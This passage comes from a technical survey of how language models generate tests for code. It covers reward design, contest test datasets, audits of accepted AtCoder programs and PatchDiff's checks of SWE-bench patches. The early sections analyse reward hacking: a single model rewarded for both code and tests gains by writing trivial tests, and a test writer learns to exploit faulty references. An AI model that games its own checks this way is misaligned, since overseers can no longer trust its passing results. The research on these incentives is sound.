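A single model that receives the rewards for both writing code and writing tests gets a total reward of 1.5 for trivial tests that the program passes, but only 1 for tests that break it completely. Code-A1 therefore uses two models. The test writer gets none of the code writer's reward, so it always gets a higher reward for finding bugs and can safely read the program.

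Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. The code writer's reward averages its pass rates on old and new tests, so reintroducing an old bug lowers its reward. The test writer gets a higher reward if its new tests are harder than the old ones.

Letting the test writer see the code writer's programs did help. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, the code writer averaged 57.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the programs were hidden. A single model that did both jobs, writing tests without seeing the programs, reached 55.9%, so separating the models didn't help by itself. At 7 billion parameters the differences were tiny, with Code-A1 averaging 70.7% and both the single model and a model trained on the dataset's tests averaging 70.4%.

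These experiments don't show that collusion happens, because Wang and colleagues never trained a single model that could see its own programs. The argument also has a gap, because GRPO compares a test only with other tests for the same prompt, so a trivial test doesn't directly receive the program's reward for passing it. Hiding the program from the model wouldn't remove the incentive either, since the model can write an easy test without reading the code.

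TCS does let one model see its own programs, and the model's tests became more useful with training. TCS avoids the conflict by using only the dataset's tests to determine the reward for a program, so the model can't raise that reward by writing weak tests. The disadvantage is that a bug the dataset's tests miss doesn't lower the reward, even if the model has learned to expose it.

### Refining tests from the candidates' behaviour

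In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use candidate programs' results to decide which tests are still missing. They ran 64 programs from eight models on each task's tests and recorded which tests each program passed. They then gave a test-writing model five programs with nearly identical records, and it had to write tests that at least one of them passed and at least one failed. Another prompt gave the model strong programs alongside programs that failed in different ways. After three rounds, the programs' average pass rate had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%.

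A model trained on the final tests averaged 49.0% on coding benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for one trained on the initial tests and 44.8% before training. This is good evidence that the final tests were better overall. The fall in the pass rate is weaker evidence, because wrong tests would lower it too.

EvolveCoder doesn't run a reference to confirm the new tests' expected outputs. It drops any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, reasoning that such a test is probably wrong. This rule can discard a correct test for a bug that nearly all the programs share, and it can keep an incorrect test if seven of the 64 programs make the same mistake. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the tests are correct.

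### What a faulty reference teaches

Using a reference avoids the guesswork of a 10% rule, but any mistake in the reference carries over to the reward. The largest-sum reference discussed earlier wrongly returns 0 for [-3, -1, -2]. A model that tests this list gets no reward for predicting the right answer, -1, but gets the full reward for predicting 0, because a correct candidate then fails the test. Training therefore teaches the model to choose all-negative lists and predict the wrong answer. UTRL and Code-A1 also use the generated tests to score programs, so the code-writing model loses reward when its program handles these lists correctly.

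The test writer doesn't read the reference, so it usually has to guess the faulty output. This gives some protection unless the mistake is common. Code-A1 has less protection because it replaces a wrong prediction with the reference's output and still rewards discrimination, so the model would gain from the fault even if it predicted -1. HarnessLLM's partial reward of 0.1 likewise requires only that the two programs differ.

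A similar problem arises when the reference gives only one of several right answers. One Code-A1 task is to find all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target, in no specified order, but the tests require an exact match with the reference's list. A correct program that prints the same sets in a different order would fail, and the test writer would be rewarded for "breaking" it.

The choice of candidates affects how often this happens. TCS, ATGen and HarnessLLM attack programs that have already failed one of the dataset's tests, so they rarely target correct programs. UTRL and Code-A1 attack whatever the code writer produces. As the code writer improves, fewer of its programs are wrong, and faults in the references account for a larger share of the successful attacks. The invented figures below assume 1,000 tasks with one program each. Tests expose 40% of wrong programs, 4% of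 the references are faulty, and the test writer exploits half of the faults it could use against a correct program.

| | 300 programs are correct | 900 programs are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on wrong programs | 280 | 40 |
| Successful attacks on correct programs | 6 | 18 |
| Share of successes that reward a reference's error | 2% | 31% |

None of the papers on TCS, ATGen, UTRL, Code-A1, HarnessLLM or EvolveCoder measures this effect. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that UTRL still depends on a reference. The TCS, Code-A1 and HarnessLLM papers list the same dependence as a limitation, but because some tasks have no reference, not because a reference might be wrong.

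TCS and HarnessLLM require each reference to pass all of the dataset's tests, and TCS uses only problems with at least 50 tests. This removes the worst references but can leave wrong programs that pass every test. Those are especially harmful as references because training rewards the model for finding inputs that the existing tests don't cover, and these programs fail only on such inputs.

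## Large collections of human submissions

Students and contestants submit both correct and incorrect programs for the same task, so a large collection of submissions can show how often tests reject correct programs and how often they expose incorrect ones. Most studies in this section use arrangement (c), in which one test suite is run on thousands of candidates that the model never sees. Running the suite is easy, but determining which candidates are actually incorrect is much harder, and the studies do this in very different ways.

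### Student programs in an introductory course

In *Automating Autograding*, Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024) gave GPT-4 the task statement and the instructor's reference program for 26 problems from an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. One prompt asked the model to summarize both in a fixed layout. Another asked it to list edge cases, check them against the summary, and write a test for each, plus 100 random tests where possible. They then ran the reference program to get the expected outputs. In an earlier version, GPT-4 also wrote the outputs and got some wrong, even after confirming that it had run the reference program as instructed.

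Students had submitted 33,749 programs, of which 26,787 compiled. GPT-4's tests and the instructor's tests gave the same verdict on 23,219 of these. Alkafaween and colleagues reviewed the other 3,568 by hand and set aside 1,051 whose behaviour was undefined or depended on something the task left unclear. These are the results for the remaining 25,736:

| Tests | Wrong programs rejected (exposure rate) | Correct programs rejected (false rejection rate) |
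|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | 8,572 of 8,595 (99.7%) | 1,234 of 17,141 (7.2%) |
| Instructor's | 7,335 of 8,595 (85.3%) | 0 of 17,141 (0%) |

The paper counts a program that passes as a "positive", so its 99.8% precision means that nearly every program that passed GPT-4's tests was correct. Flag precision, the share of programs rejected by those tests that were wrong, was 87%. The instructor's suite and GPT-4's had the same overall accuracy, 95.1%, but all 1,260 of the instructor suite's errors were wrong programs that passed, while 98% of GPT-4's 1,257 errors were correct programs that failed.

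Almost all the false rejections came from invalid tests for two problems. In one problem, the program has to draw a path across a grid from a cell containing 1 to a cell containing 2. GPT-4 wrote a test with both in the same cell, so the 2 overwrote the 1 and the path had no start. This test alone rejected 363 of the 368 correct programs. In the other, the program has to change the letters between two positions in a string, and the problem statement guarantees that the positions are valid and in order. GPT-4 tested a negative position and a start that came after the end, and 861 correct programs failed. For the other 24 problems, the tests rejected ten of about 15,800 correct programs. The system discarded a test only if it crashed the reference, so a validator would probably have prevented nearly all the false rejections.

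GPT-4's tests missed only 23 wrong programs. One was supposed to recognise palindromes, but it added up the character codes in each half of the word and compared the totals, so it would accept "abab". The instructor's tests missed more. For a problem about reversing the digits of a number, they let through 789 programs that failed on inputs such as 0 and 1000. Another problem asks for the position of a given number in a table, but the instructor's tests only searched for -1, so a program that always looked for -1 passed them all.

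Alkafaween and colleagues checked a program by hand only when the suites disagreed, so a wrong program that passed both counts as correct, which inflates both exposure rates. The rates also exclude 1,051 programs. In 757 of them, the only issue was what to do when the number isn't in the table, which the problem statement doesn't specify. GPT-4's tests rejected 1,011 of the excluded programs. If an instructor considered all 1,051 correct, the false rejection rate would be about 12% instead of 7.2%.

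### Writing tests for whole datasets

Contest sites publish their problems and often the contestants' programs, but most keep their tests secret, so researchers who want to train or grade models on these problems have to produce their own tests. Among the older datasets, CodeContests made random changes to existing inputs, which often broke the problem's constraints, and TACO had a language model write inputs directly, which kept the inputs small. In newer projects, the model writes programs that generate the inputs.

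*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to build HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 problems. For each problem, the model writes ten small inputs directly and a generator for random ones. If the answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", it instead writes a generator for each category, because random inputs might nearly all have the same answer. It also describes several flawed programs that someone might write and creates inputs intended to make them fail.

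Inputs aimed at a particular flaw are especially useful for finding slow programs. Suppose a task asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root, and a candidate program walks from each node up to the root. In a random tree the walks are short, so the program finishes quickly. In a single chain of 100,000 nodes, the walks total about 5 billion steps.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on keeping inputs valid. One agent writes a generator and about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and special cases. Another writes a validator, whose error messages go back to the first agent until every input passes. Wang and colleagues tried each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which reveals validators that are too strict. They had no automatic way to find validators that overlook a constraint. Their validators accepted only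 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests.

These systems depend on the model's ability to anticipate mistakes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGA, a system that draws on human submissions instead. The model reads ten correct human programs for a problem and identifies the special cases they had to handle. It also compares a contestant's correct program with their last wrong attempt and looks for inputs on which the two differ. This comparison is close to a solution attack in which the contestant's corrected program is the reference. The model then writes scripts that produce the test inputs.

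*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses submissions to improve a test generator. GPT-5 writes the generator, and the system runs the resulting tests on programs already labelled correct or wrong. GPT-5 then gets a report of the correct programs that failed and the wrong ones that passed, and revises the generator. The loop ends after three rounds, or sooner if the tests accept at least 95% of the correct programs and reject at least 90% of the wrong ones.

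A reference program supplies the expected outputs in all four projects. HardTests runs up to eight human-written programs and requires two of them to produce the same output on more than 90% of the inputs. Models also write checkers for problems with more than one correct output. About a quarter of the problems in HardTests need a checker.

### How well the generated suites separate programs

These papers, too, count a passing program as a positive. Their "recall" or "true positive rate" is the share of correct programs that pass, so the false rejection rate is 100% minus that share. Their "true negative rate" is the exposure rate.

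He and colleagues took 800 Codeforces problems with ten human submissions each and compared three suites, using Codeforces' verdicts as labels. They report precision instead of an exposure rate. The figures are averages over four levels of difficulty:

| Tests | Share of passing programs that are correct | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 81.5% | 19.2% |
| CodeContests | 77.9% | 13.7% |
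| HardTests | 79.1% | 7.0% |

HardTests rejected far fewer correct programs than the older suites, but it doesn't have the highest precision. The number of wrong programs that pass, for each correct program in the sample, is

recall × (1 - precision) / precision.

On the easiest problems, this comes to about 3 wrong programs per 100 correct ones for TACO and 7 for HardTests. TACO also accepted fewer wrong programs at the other three levels. Its tests reject more correct programs as well as more wrong ones, which invalid inputs could cause.

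HardTests did much better on programs written by models. For programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its precision was 79.2%, compared with 61.0% for TACO and 51.6% for CodeContests. He et al. attribute this to slow programs, which made up 30% of the models' wrong programs but 15% of the wrong human ones. Large inputs expose slow programs, and TACO and CodeContests have few large inputs.

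Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 1.72 million labelled submissions to 10,166 problems. For each problem, they calculated how often the tests rejected wrong programs and how often they accepted correct ones. For more than 4,000 problems, the original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid inputs and the lack of checkers. With the largest version of CodeContests+, almost twice as many problems had good rates on both measures as with the original tests.

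Cai and colleagues compared all these datasets on a pool of about 11 million labelled submissions:

| Tests | Exposure rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 81.5% | 14.8% |
| CodeContests+, about 25 tests per problem | 86.0% | 14.3% |
| CodeContests+, about 97 tests per problem | 89.4% | 16.2% |
| HardTests | 89.2% | 31.9% |
| CodeContests-O before feedback | 89.4% | 14.0% |
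| CodeContests-O after three rounds | 90.9% | 10.6% |

The last row favors CodeContests-O because the scoring programs include the ones that supplied the feedback. A suite revised to handle particular programs may do less well on new ones. The row with results from before feedback is a fairer comparison. It shows a small advantage over CodeContests+, although CodeContests-O uses fewer than half as many tests as the largest version of CodeContests+.

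Some of the figures also conflict with those in the other papers. If CodeContests rejects at least 90% of the correct programs for 4,000 of 10,166 problems, it accepts at most about 65% of correct programs per problem on average. Cai and colleagues report 85%. They first removed programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, and they tested the effect of adding checkers, so differences in the programs and the comparison method may explain the gap.

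The reported false rejection rates for HardTests differ more, at 7.0% in one paper and 31.9% in the other. Cai and colleagues suggest that HardTests rejects valid programs because it focuses on edge cases. A missing checker or a slower computer seems a more likely cause, since a correct program should pass any valid test, however unusual, if it has enough time and memory, but neither paper settles this. A false rejection rate depends on the whole testing setup, not just the inputs.

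#### SAGA and the missing half

Ma and colleagues report how well SAGA exposes wrong programs but give no false rejection rate in their main results. They tested it on 270 recent problems with an average of 41 wrong submissions each. (Their benchmark, TCGBench, is a different dataset from Cao and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.) With 50 tests per problem, SAGA exposed 90.6% of the wrong programs, compared with 81.1% for random inputs from a model-written generator. It exposed 88.0% using only the correct human programs and 88.2% using only the pairs of wrong and corrected programs, so both sources contribute.

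They also report "verifier accuracy", the share of problems for which the tests expose every known wrong program. SAGA reached 32.6% and random inputs 16.7%. These figures are far below the exposure rate of 90.6% because a suite has to catch all of a problem's wrong programs, about 41 of them. If it caught each one independently with probability 0.906, it would catch all 41 less than 2% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the missed programs must cluster in certain problems.

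Adding more random tests helps less and less. Ma and colleagues describe this with a formula from survey sampling, in which n tests whose results have an average correlation of ρ are worth only

n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

independent tests. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If each test exposes a bug with probability 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests is worth only ten independent ones, which would expose 1 - 0.8^10, or 89%, of the bugs. The formula fits their curves, but it isn't a true ceiling. Any bug that the generator can trigger will appear eventually if the tester keeps drawing new inputs. The curve flattens because some bugs are very unlikely to appear, just as in the earlier example where p varied between bugs.

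#### Does training with better tests help?

Researchers can also compare test suites by training models with them, since a model should learn more from accurate rewards. Cai and colleagues trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model with different datasets. The model scored 25.1% on a coding benchmark before training, 26.5% after training with HardTests, 27.1% with CodeContests, 29.6% with the largest CodeContests+ and 34.6% with CodeContests-O. These results support the claim that CodeContests-O has better tests, and they don't depend directly on the labels used to score the tests.

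He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 problems found in both HardTests and TACO. Training with TACO's tests lowered its score from 38.5% to 37.0%, while training with HardTests' tests raised it to 39.4%. But they measured this on only 105 problems, so the gap between the two results is fewer than three problems.

### Coding agents as auditors of AtCoder

All the scores above treat a contest site's verdicts as correct. Xie and colleagues studied how often those verdicts are wrong. They chose 106 AtCoder problems of medium difficulty, each with only one correct output per input, and collected up to 200 accepted C++ programs per problem, 20,375 in total. Five coding agents then wrote up to 50 inputs per problem. The agents saw the problem statement and one accepted program, but not the programs under audit or AtCoder's tests.

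The expected output came from a vote among eight accepted programs per problem, including the one that the agents saw. The most thorough audit used the tests written by OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4:

| Step | Programs |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong output or crashed on Codex's tests, but not on AtCoder's | 746 |
| Timed out on AtCoder's tests when Xie and colleagues reran them | -10 |
| Did not fail the same way every time | -7 |
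| Reproducible flags | 729 |
| A larger vote contradicted the expected output | -125 |
| Differed only by rounding | -15 |
| Confirmed wrong | 589 |

The larger vote used 80 accepted programs. Xie and colleagues withdrew a flag if most of these programs gave the same output as the flagged program. Of the 125 withdrawn flags, 123 came from a single problem, where the majority output of the eight references differed from that of most accepted programs. They confirmed this with all 200 programs in the sample.

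That one problem lowered flag precision from 97% to 81%. Of the 729 reproducible flags, 589 survived, compared with 589 of 606 when the problem is excluded. The false flags clustered in that problem, as they tend to when a problem's expected output is wrong.

The voting rule would also miss a mistake that most contestants made and AtCoder's tests did not catch, so 589 is a conservative count.

#### What kinds of bugs did AtCoder miss?

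Of the 589 programs, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. They covered 74 of the 106 problems, and few were near-copies of one another. Some fail on tiny inputs. One program searches for repeated pieces of text by filling in a table, but it handles the first row separately and does not update the best length there, so it prints 0 instead of 1 for the text "aa". Another, which should count numbers that meet certain conditions, prints 3 instead of 2 for the input 3 because it includes a value that the problem statement excludes. A third crashes on the input 3 2 2 because it writes past the end of an array.

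Codex looked for such cases systematically. According to a model that labelled its logs, it wrote its own wrong programs for all 106 problems, and for 103 of them it ran a wrong program against the reference to find an input on which the two programs differed. So although Codex never saw a real candidate, it carried out solution attacks on candidates it had invented. These attacks may not have been essential, because in a separate test on 24 Codeforces problems, an agent without feedback from invented candidates found additional bugs almost as quickly as one that had it.

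#### Five agents and invalid inputs

The other four agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in two different agent programs, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each of the five agents, including Codex, confirmed between 514 and 597 wrong programs. They found many of the same ones, but Codex missed 317 of the 906 that the five confirmed in total.

Without validators, the 1,094 programs that failed only on invalid inputs would have been counted as wrong, raising the share of wrong programs from 4.4% to 9.8%. The validity check removed none of Codex's 589 findings, so the other four agents' tests apparently flagged these programs.

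Xie and colleagues checked the confirmed cases in two more ways. A model wrote new solutions without seeing the expected outputs, and these agreed with the expected output for all of Codex's 589 findings. On one problem, the model's solution was at first based on the same misreading of the statement as the wrong programs, and a brute-force program resolved the error. One of the researchers examined a sample of 203 of the 906 findings and overturned none. Of these, 202 were chosen at random, and finding no errors among them puts the likely share of false findings below about 1.9%.

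#### How much does one reference miss?

Xie and colleagues re-scored the 589 findings with fewer references. A single reference exposed 92.5% of them and would have missed about 44 programs. Three references exposed all 589. The missed programs all gave wrong answers, probably because the single reference sometimes contained the same mistake as the candidate.

The 7.5% covers only missed bugs. A single reference can also produce a false flag when it is wrong and the candidate is right, but the 7.5% excludes these cases because its calculation starts from confirmed bugs. Three references were enough here, but they don't guarantee a right answer elsewhere, since eight weren't enough for the problem with 123 withdrawn flags.

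#### Known wrong programs

To estimate what share of wrong programs the tests expose, Xie and colleagues also ran them on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. The audit of accepted programs couldn't provide this rate, because nobody knows how many wrong ones remain. The five agents' suites exposed 91.9% to 93.2% of the rejected programs, and random inputs exposed 82.7%. AtCoder's own tests exposed 93.6%, short of 100% mainly because timeouts didn't count.

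Codex had an exposure rate of 93.0%. It also flagged 140 accepted programs because of a wrong expected output or rounding, about 0.7% of the accepted programs not confirmed wrong. This is the closest figure to a false rejection rate, and later corrections removed all 140. The two rates come from different sets of programs. Xie and colleagues didn't remove invalid inputs when they tested the rejected programs, and between 0.08% and 3.8% of those inputs were invalid, depending on the agent.

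AtCoder's tests are still slightly better at catching common mistakes. They rejected 1,136 programs whose bugs Codex's tests missed. But the agents' tests found hundreds of bugs that AtCoder's had missed, so a site would catch more bugs by using both.

### New Codeforces problems

The agents may have seen the AtCoder problems, or discussions of them, during training. Xie and colleagues therefore ran another comparison on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, after the January cutoff for Claude Opus 4.8's training data. They compared an agent running this model with their own versions of earlier methods, which used the same model where they needed one. Various models, not people, wrote the candidate programs. Of 1,964 attempts, 596 compiled and passed the examples in the problem statements, and the researchers found 63 of those to be wrong.

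| Method | Share of the 63 exposed by 50 inputs |
|---|---|
| Coding agent | 95.2% |
| CodeContests+ | 80.9% |
| EvalPlus-style (changes to inputs that a model wrote) | 71.1% |
| CodeContests | 50.5% |
| Random inputs | 45.3% |

The agent's lead over CodeContests+ is about nine programs. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 2.8 to 33.1 percentage points, so the agent was probably better, but how much better is very uncertain. With 20 inputs, the interval includes zero.

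The 63 programs also exclude any buggy program that every method missed, because a program entered the pool only if at least one method exposed it. The 95.2% exposure rate is therefore relative to this pool, and the true rate is probably lower. However, other methods had also exposed every program in the pool, so the agent didn't bias it in its own favour.

The score for CodeContests+ also calls for caution because it comes from a single run. When Xie and colleagues repeated that method four times with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 19 of the problems, its coverage ranged from 16% to 68%. They used the same problems to test whether the agent did better because it could run code. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an agent that could check its inputs against the reference and revise them exposed 90.3% of the wrong programs. Inputs from a single answer by the same model exposed 66.5% on average, and a mixture of inputs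 from four answers exposed 79.0%. The gap between the agent and the mixture could be due to chance.

Voting among the model-written programs would have introduced errors here, although a vote among human programs had corrected the references on AtCoder. In 15 cases, the most common output among the model-written programs differed from that of the human references. Brute force showed that the references were right in 13 of these cases, and Xie and colleagues judged them right in the other two, where the inputs were too large for brute force.

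### An earlier audit of official tests

Before coding agents existed, researchers had found that official tests accept some incorrect programs. In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) used random inputs and comparisons between programs to check 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems. They found 3,440 bugs, and 43.4% of the problems had at least one accepted program that was wrong.

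That is about 0.6% of the programs, compared with 2.9% for Codex alone in the newer audit, which found wrong programs for 70% of its problems. Stronger tests probably explain part of the difference. But Xie and colleagues chose problems of medium difficulty and looked at only the first 200 accepted programs for each, so the two rates don't measure progress on the same task.

*Who Judges the Judge* also shows why common measures of test quality can mislead. For 88.2% of the accepted-but-wrong programs, the official tests ran every line of code, and for 78.9% they covered both outcomes of every decision. Running a faulty line exposes the fault only if the input leads to a wrong answer. In the largest-sum example, the test [4, -2, 5] runs every line of the wrong program and still gets the right answer. A stricter measure is the share of small changes to a program that the tests detect. The official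 tests detected every such change for 32.5% of the wrong programs, so even a perfect score on this measure didn't guarantee that a program was correct.

The research also produced *TrickyBugs* (2024), a dataset of 3,043 programs for 324 tasks that passed existing tests but still have bugs, selected from about 400,000 submissions. Typical collections of rejected submissions, by contrast, include many programs that fail an ordinary test. In a follow-up paper, *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues had a model write variants of a suspect program and an input generator, so that testing can begin without a reference solution.

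### When a correct test counts as a mistake

Incorrect programs that were accepted distort any study that uses official verdicts as labels. Suppose a site has accepted 1,000 programs and 44 of them are wrong, close to the share confirmed on AtCoder. A perfect test suite would reject only those 44. If a study labels all 1,000 as correct, the perfect suite will appear to have a false rejection rate of 4.4%, while an empty suite, which rejects nothing, will have a rate of 0%.

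The effect can be large on real programs. In the autograding study, a hand review found that GPT-4's tests rejected 7.2% of correct programs. If Alkafaween and colleagues had treated the instructor's verdicts as the truth, the 1,260 wrong programs that GPT-4's tests caught and the instructor's missed would have counted as false rejections too, nearly doubling the false rejection rate to 13.6% (2,494 of 18,401).

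The same problem affects the scores for HardTests, CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O. HardTests rejected 7.0% of "correct" programs and CodeContests-O rejected 10.6%, but some of those programs are probably wrong. Subtracting 4.4 points from each score wouldn't correct for this, because the share of wrong programs varies with the site and the problem. The ambiguity also makes trends hard to interpret. CodeContests+ rejected 14.3% of accepted programs with about 25 tests per problem and 16.2% with about 97. The extra tests may have found more real bugs or included invalid inputs that the validators missed. Someone would have to examine the newly rejected programs to find out.

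Exposure rates have a related weakness because only programs that failed the official tests are labelled wrong, which leaves out programs whose bugs those tests miss. A suite can therefore score well by imitating the official tests, but catching bugs they miss doesn't raise its score. In the AtCoder audit, Codex's tests scored slightly below the official ones on rejected programs, yet they found bugs in 589 programs that the official tests had accepted.

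In CodeContests-O, the labels affect the tests as well as the scores. Xie and colleagues point out that when an incorrect program that was accepted fails a new test, the feedback reports that a correct program has failed, and the model is supposed to repair the test. The loop can therefore remove the tests that would have improved on the official ones.

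## Repository code: comparing a candidate patch with the gold patch

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark for coding agents that change large existing programs. It draws on issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a patch (a set of edits to that code). SWE-bench then runs tests that the developers wrote or changed for their own fix, called the gold patch. The project with the gold patch applied is the reference program, and the project with the agent's patch applied is the candidate. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that OpenAI made with 93 software developers, who screened out vague issues and unfair tests.

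### Why repositories are harder than contests

An issue usually describes one failure, so the gold patch contains choices that the issue doesn't specify, such as the wording of an error message or the result for an empty list. An agent can choose differently and still fix the problem. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which 10% of the issues lacked information that a solver needed, such as a required name or an exact string. Few software projects have a checker that could accept these different choices.

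Inputs are also harder to produce than in a contest, where an input is a text file. A function in Django, a framework for building websites, may need a configured database and several linked objects before anyone can call it. The attacking model therefore has to write a whole test, which builds this state, calls the function and checks the result.

Repository code also has no validator to check whether a test input is valid. Python lets a caller pass almost any value to a function, and many functions don't document which values they are meant to handle. If two patches behave differently when a function receives no input, one of them may have a bug, or the call may be invalid.

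Researchers met these problems earlier in studying automated repair of Java programs. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) ran the RGT experiment described earlier on patches from 14 repair systems. Wu and colleagues trace the experiment's six false alarms to inputs that violated a function's preconditions and to imperfections or optimisations in the human fix that a correct patch need not copy.

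People don't always agree about a patch. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, and all five agreed for only 118 patches (62%). The study also used two test generators. One exposed 27 patches and the other 31, but they had only seven in common, so each generator missed most of the patches the other exposed.

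The review also shows that a filter may reject few correct patches in one set but many in another. PATCH-SIM, which judges patches without a reference by how much they change the program's behaviour, rejected none of 29 correct patches in its first evaluation. But in a later study of ten repair tools, it reduced the number of cases in which the top-ranked patch was correct from 176 to 127.

### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

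Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, adapted the solution attack to repositories. They collected 877 patches by three agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, PatchDiff, compares each patch with the gold patch as follows:

1. It skips any patch whose code is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of calls from each test to a function that one of the patches changed. The first function in the chain that isn't test code becomes a target. PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains.
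3. For each target, the model sees both patches, the related code from before either patch, and an example chain of calls for each version. It reasons about how the patches affect the target, then writes a test file that should pass under one patch and fail under the other. PatchDiff asks for ten such files per target.
4. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model sees the results from the gold version and repairs the tests so that they pass there. It gets two rounds of repair.
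5. PatchDiff discards tests that exercise functions other than the targets. It runs the others 20 times on each version and keeps a test that passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

The choice of targets partly makes up for the missing validator. Developers already test these functions directly, so they presumably care how the functions behave. But PatchDiff doesn't check whether the new test calls them with sensible arguments.

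A test that passes under the candidate patch and fails under the gold patch also counts as a difference, so the model doesn't have to identify which behaviour is right. People decide later what the difference means.

The rule for repeated runs can let flaky tests through because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it requires consistent results only from the version that passes. Suppose a test fails at random in one run out of 20, whichever patch is in place. It passes 20 runs in a row with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance that it does so under exactly one of the two patches is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or 46%, so PatchDiff would keep nearly half of such tests. Also requiring 20 failures from the other version would remove almost all of them, but it would also remove some tests that expose real, intermittent bugs.

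PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%, using only the small GPT-4o-mini model. Wang and colleagues also tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose projects used a recent enough version of Python. PatchDiff distinguished 56 of these from the gold patch, while neither of the other tools distinguished any. Pynguin and CoverUp are designed to run as much of the code as possible, not to look for differences. They also produced tests for few of the patches, three for Pynguin and 40 for CoverUp, partly because CoverUp couldn't set up things like Django's database.

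A much simpler check gives a rough exposure rate for PatchDiff. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix. Wang and colleagues ran all the other test files too, and found that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) broke something. PatchDiff had flagged 45 of those 68 (66%), along with 215 patches that passed every developer test. The two checks find largely different problems, and a patch that PatchDiff doesn't flag may well be wrong.

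### What the differences meant

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand, using the issue, the code and the test results.

| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | Broke something that had worked (11), fixed only part of the issue (6), made a harmful unneeded change (3), contained a plain coding error (2) |
| Correct | 4 | The gold patch made a change unrelated to the issue (2), the test used an invalid input (2) |
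| Undecided | 51 | The issue doesn't say which behaviour is right |

One of the wrong patches is for SymPy, an algebra library. Setting `evaluate` to False stops SymPy from simplifying expressions. With that setting, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, although neither coordinate is imaginary. The check took the imaginary part of each coordinate, but without simplification the result was an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true. The gold patch explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is non-zero, while the candidate skips the whole check whenever `evaluate` is False.

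| Point created with `evaluate` set to False | Original code | Candidate | Gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Error | Creates the point | Creates the point |
| (i, 1) | Error | Creates the point | Error |

Both patches passed SWE-bench's tests. PatchDiff generated a test for the point (i, 1), where the patches behave differently. The issue doesn't mention imaginary coordinates, but SymPy already had a rule against them, stated in its error message. So the project's existing behaviour, as well as the gold patch, is evidence that the candidate is wrong.

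In one undecided case, from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure in Python's pickle format raised an error because the figure's canvas can't be saved. The candidate patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to "None" when the figure is loaded. The gold patch looks the canvas up whenever the program needs it, so it is still available after loading. Both patches remove the error, but the issue doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available after loading, which is a reasonable question for the developers.

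In another pair, the gold patch looks worse than the candidate. SymPy was printing one-item tuples (Python's fixed lists) without the comma that Python requires. The candidate adds a comma only to one-item tuples. The gold patch adds one before the closing bracket of every tuple, so it prints (1, 2) as (1, 2,), which means the same thing, and an empty tuple as (,), which isn't valid Python. A test that compared the two patches' printed text would flag the candidate in both cases, although its output is fine. Wang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate a type of difference and don't say how they judged it.

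Candidate patches with extra changes seem more likely to be wrong. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from something that the candidate changed and the gold patch did not, and eight of those patches (38%) were wrong. Of the other 56, 14 (25%) were wrong. The samples are too small to show that the rates really differ, but an agent's unrequested edits are an obvious place to look for errors.

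### From 77 patches to an inflated score

Flag precision ranges from 29% (22 of 77) if all 51 undecided patches are acceptable to 95% (73 of 77) if all of them are wrong. Among the 26 patches with a clear verdict, 85% were wrong, but this rate can't be extended to the undecided ones, because clear-cut errors are easier to recognise than harmless differences in unspecified behaviour.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all the passing patches were wrong. They assume that the 260 flagged patches contain the same share of wrong ones as the sample, then add the 23 patches that failed the developers' other tests without being flagged by PatchDiff:

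(260 × 22/77 + 23) / 877 = (74.3 + 23) / 877 = 11.1%

The small difference from the published figure is probably rounding. The roughly 97 wrong patches, out of 1,500 attempts by three agents at 500 tasks each, inflate the agents' scores by about 6.5 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 6.4, which matches 11.0% of the agents' average score of 58.5%. Its abstract gives 6.2, which doesn't match any calculation in the paper and may be left over from an earlier draft.

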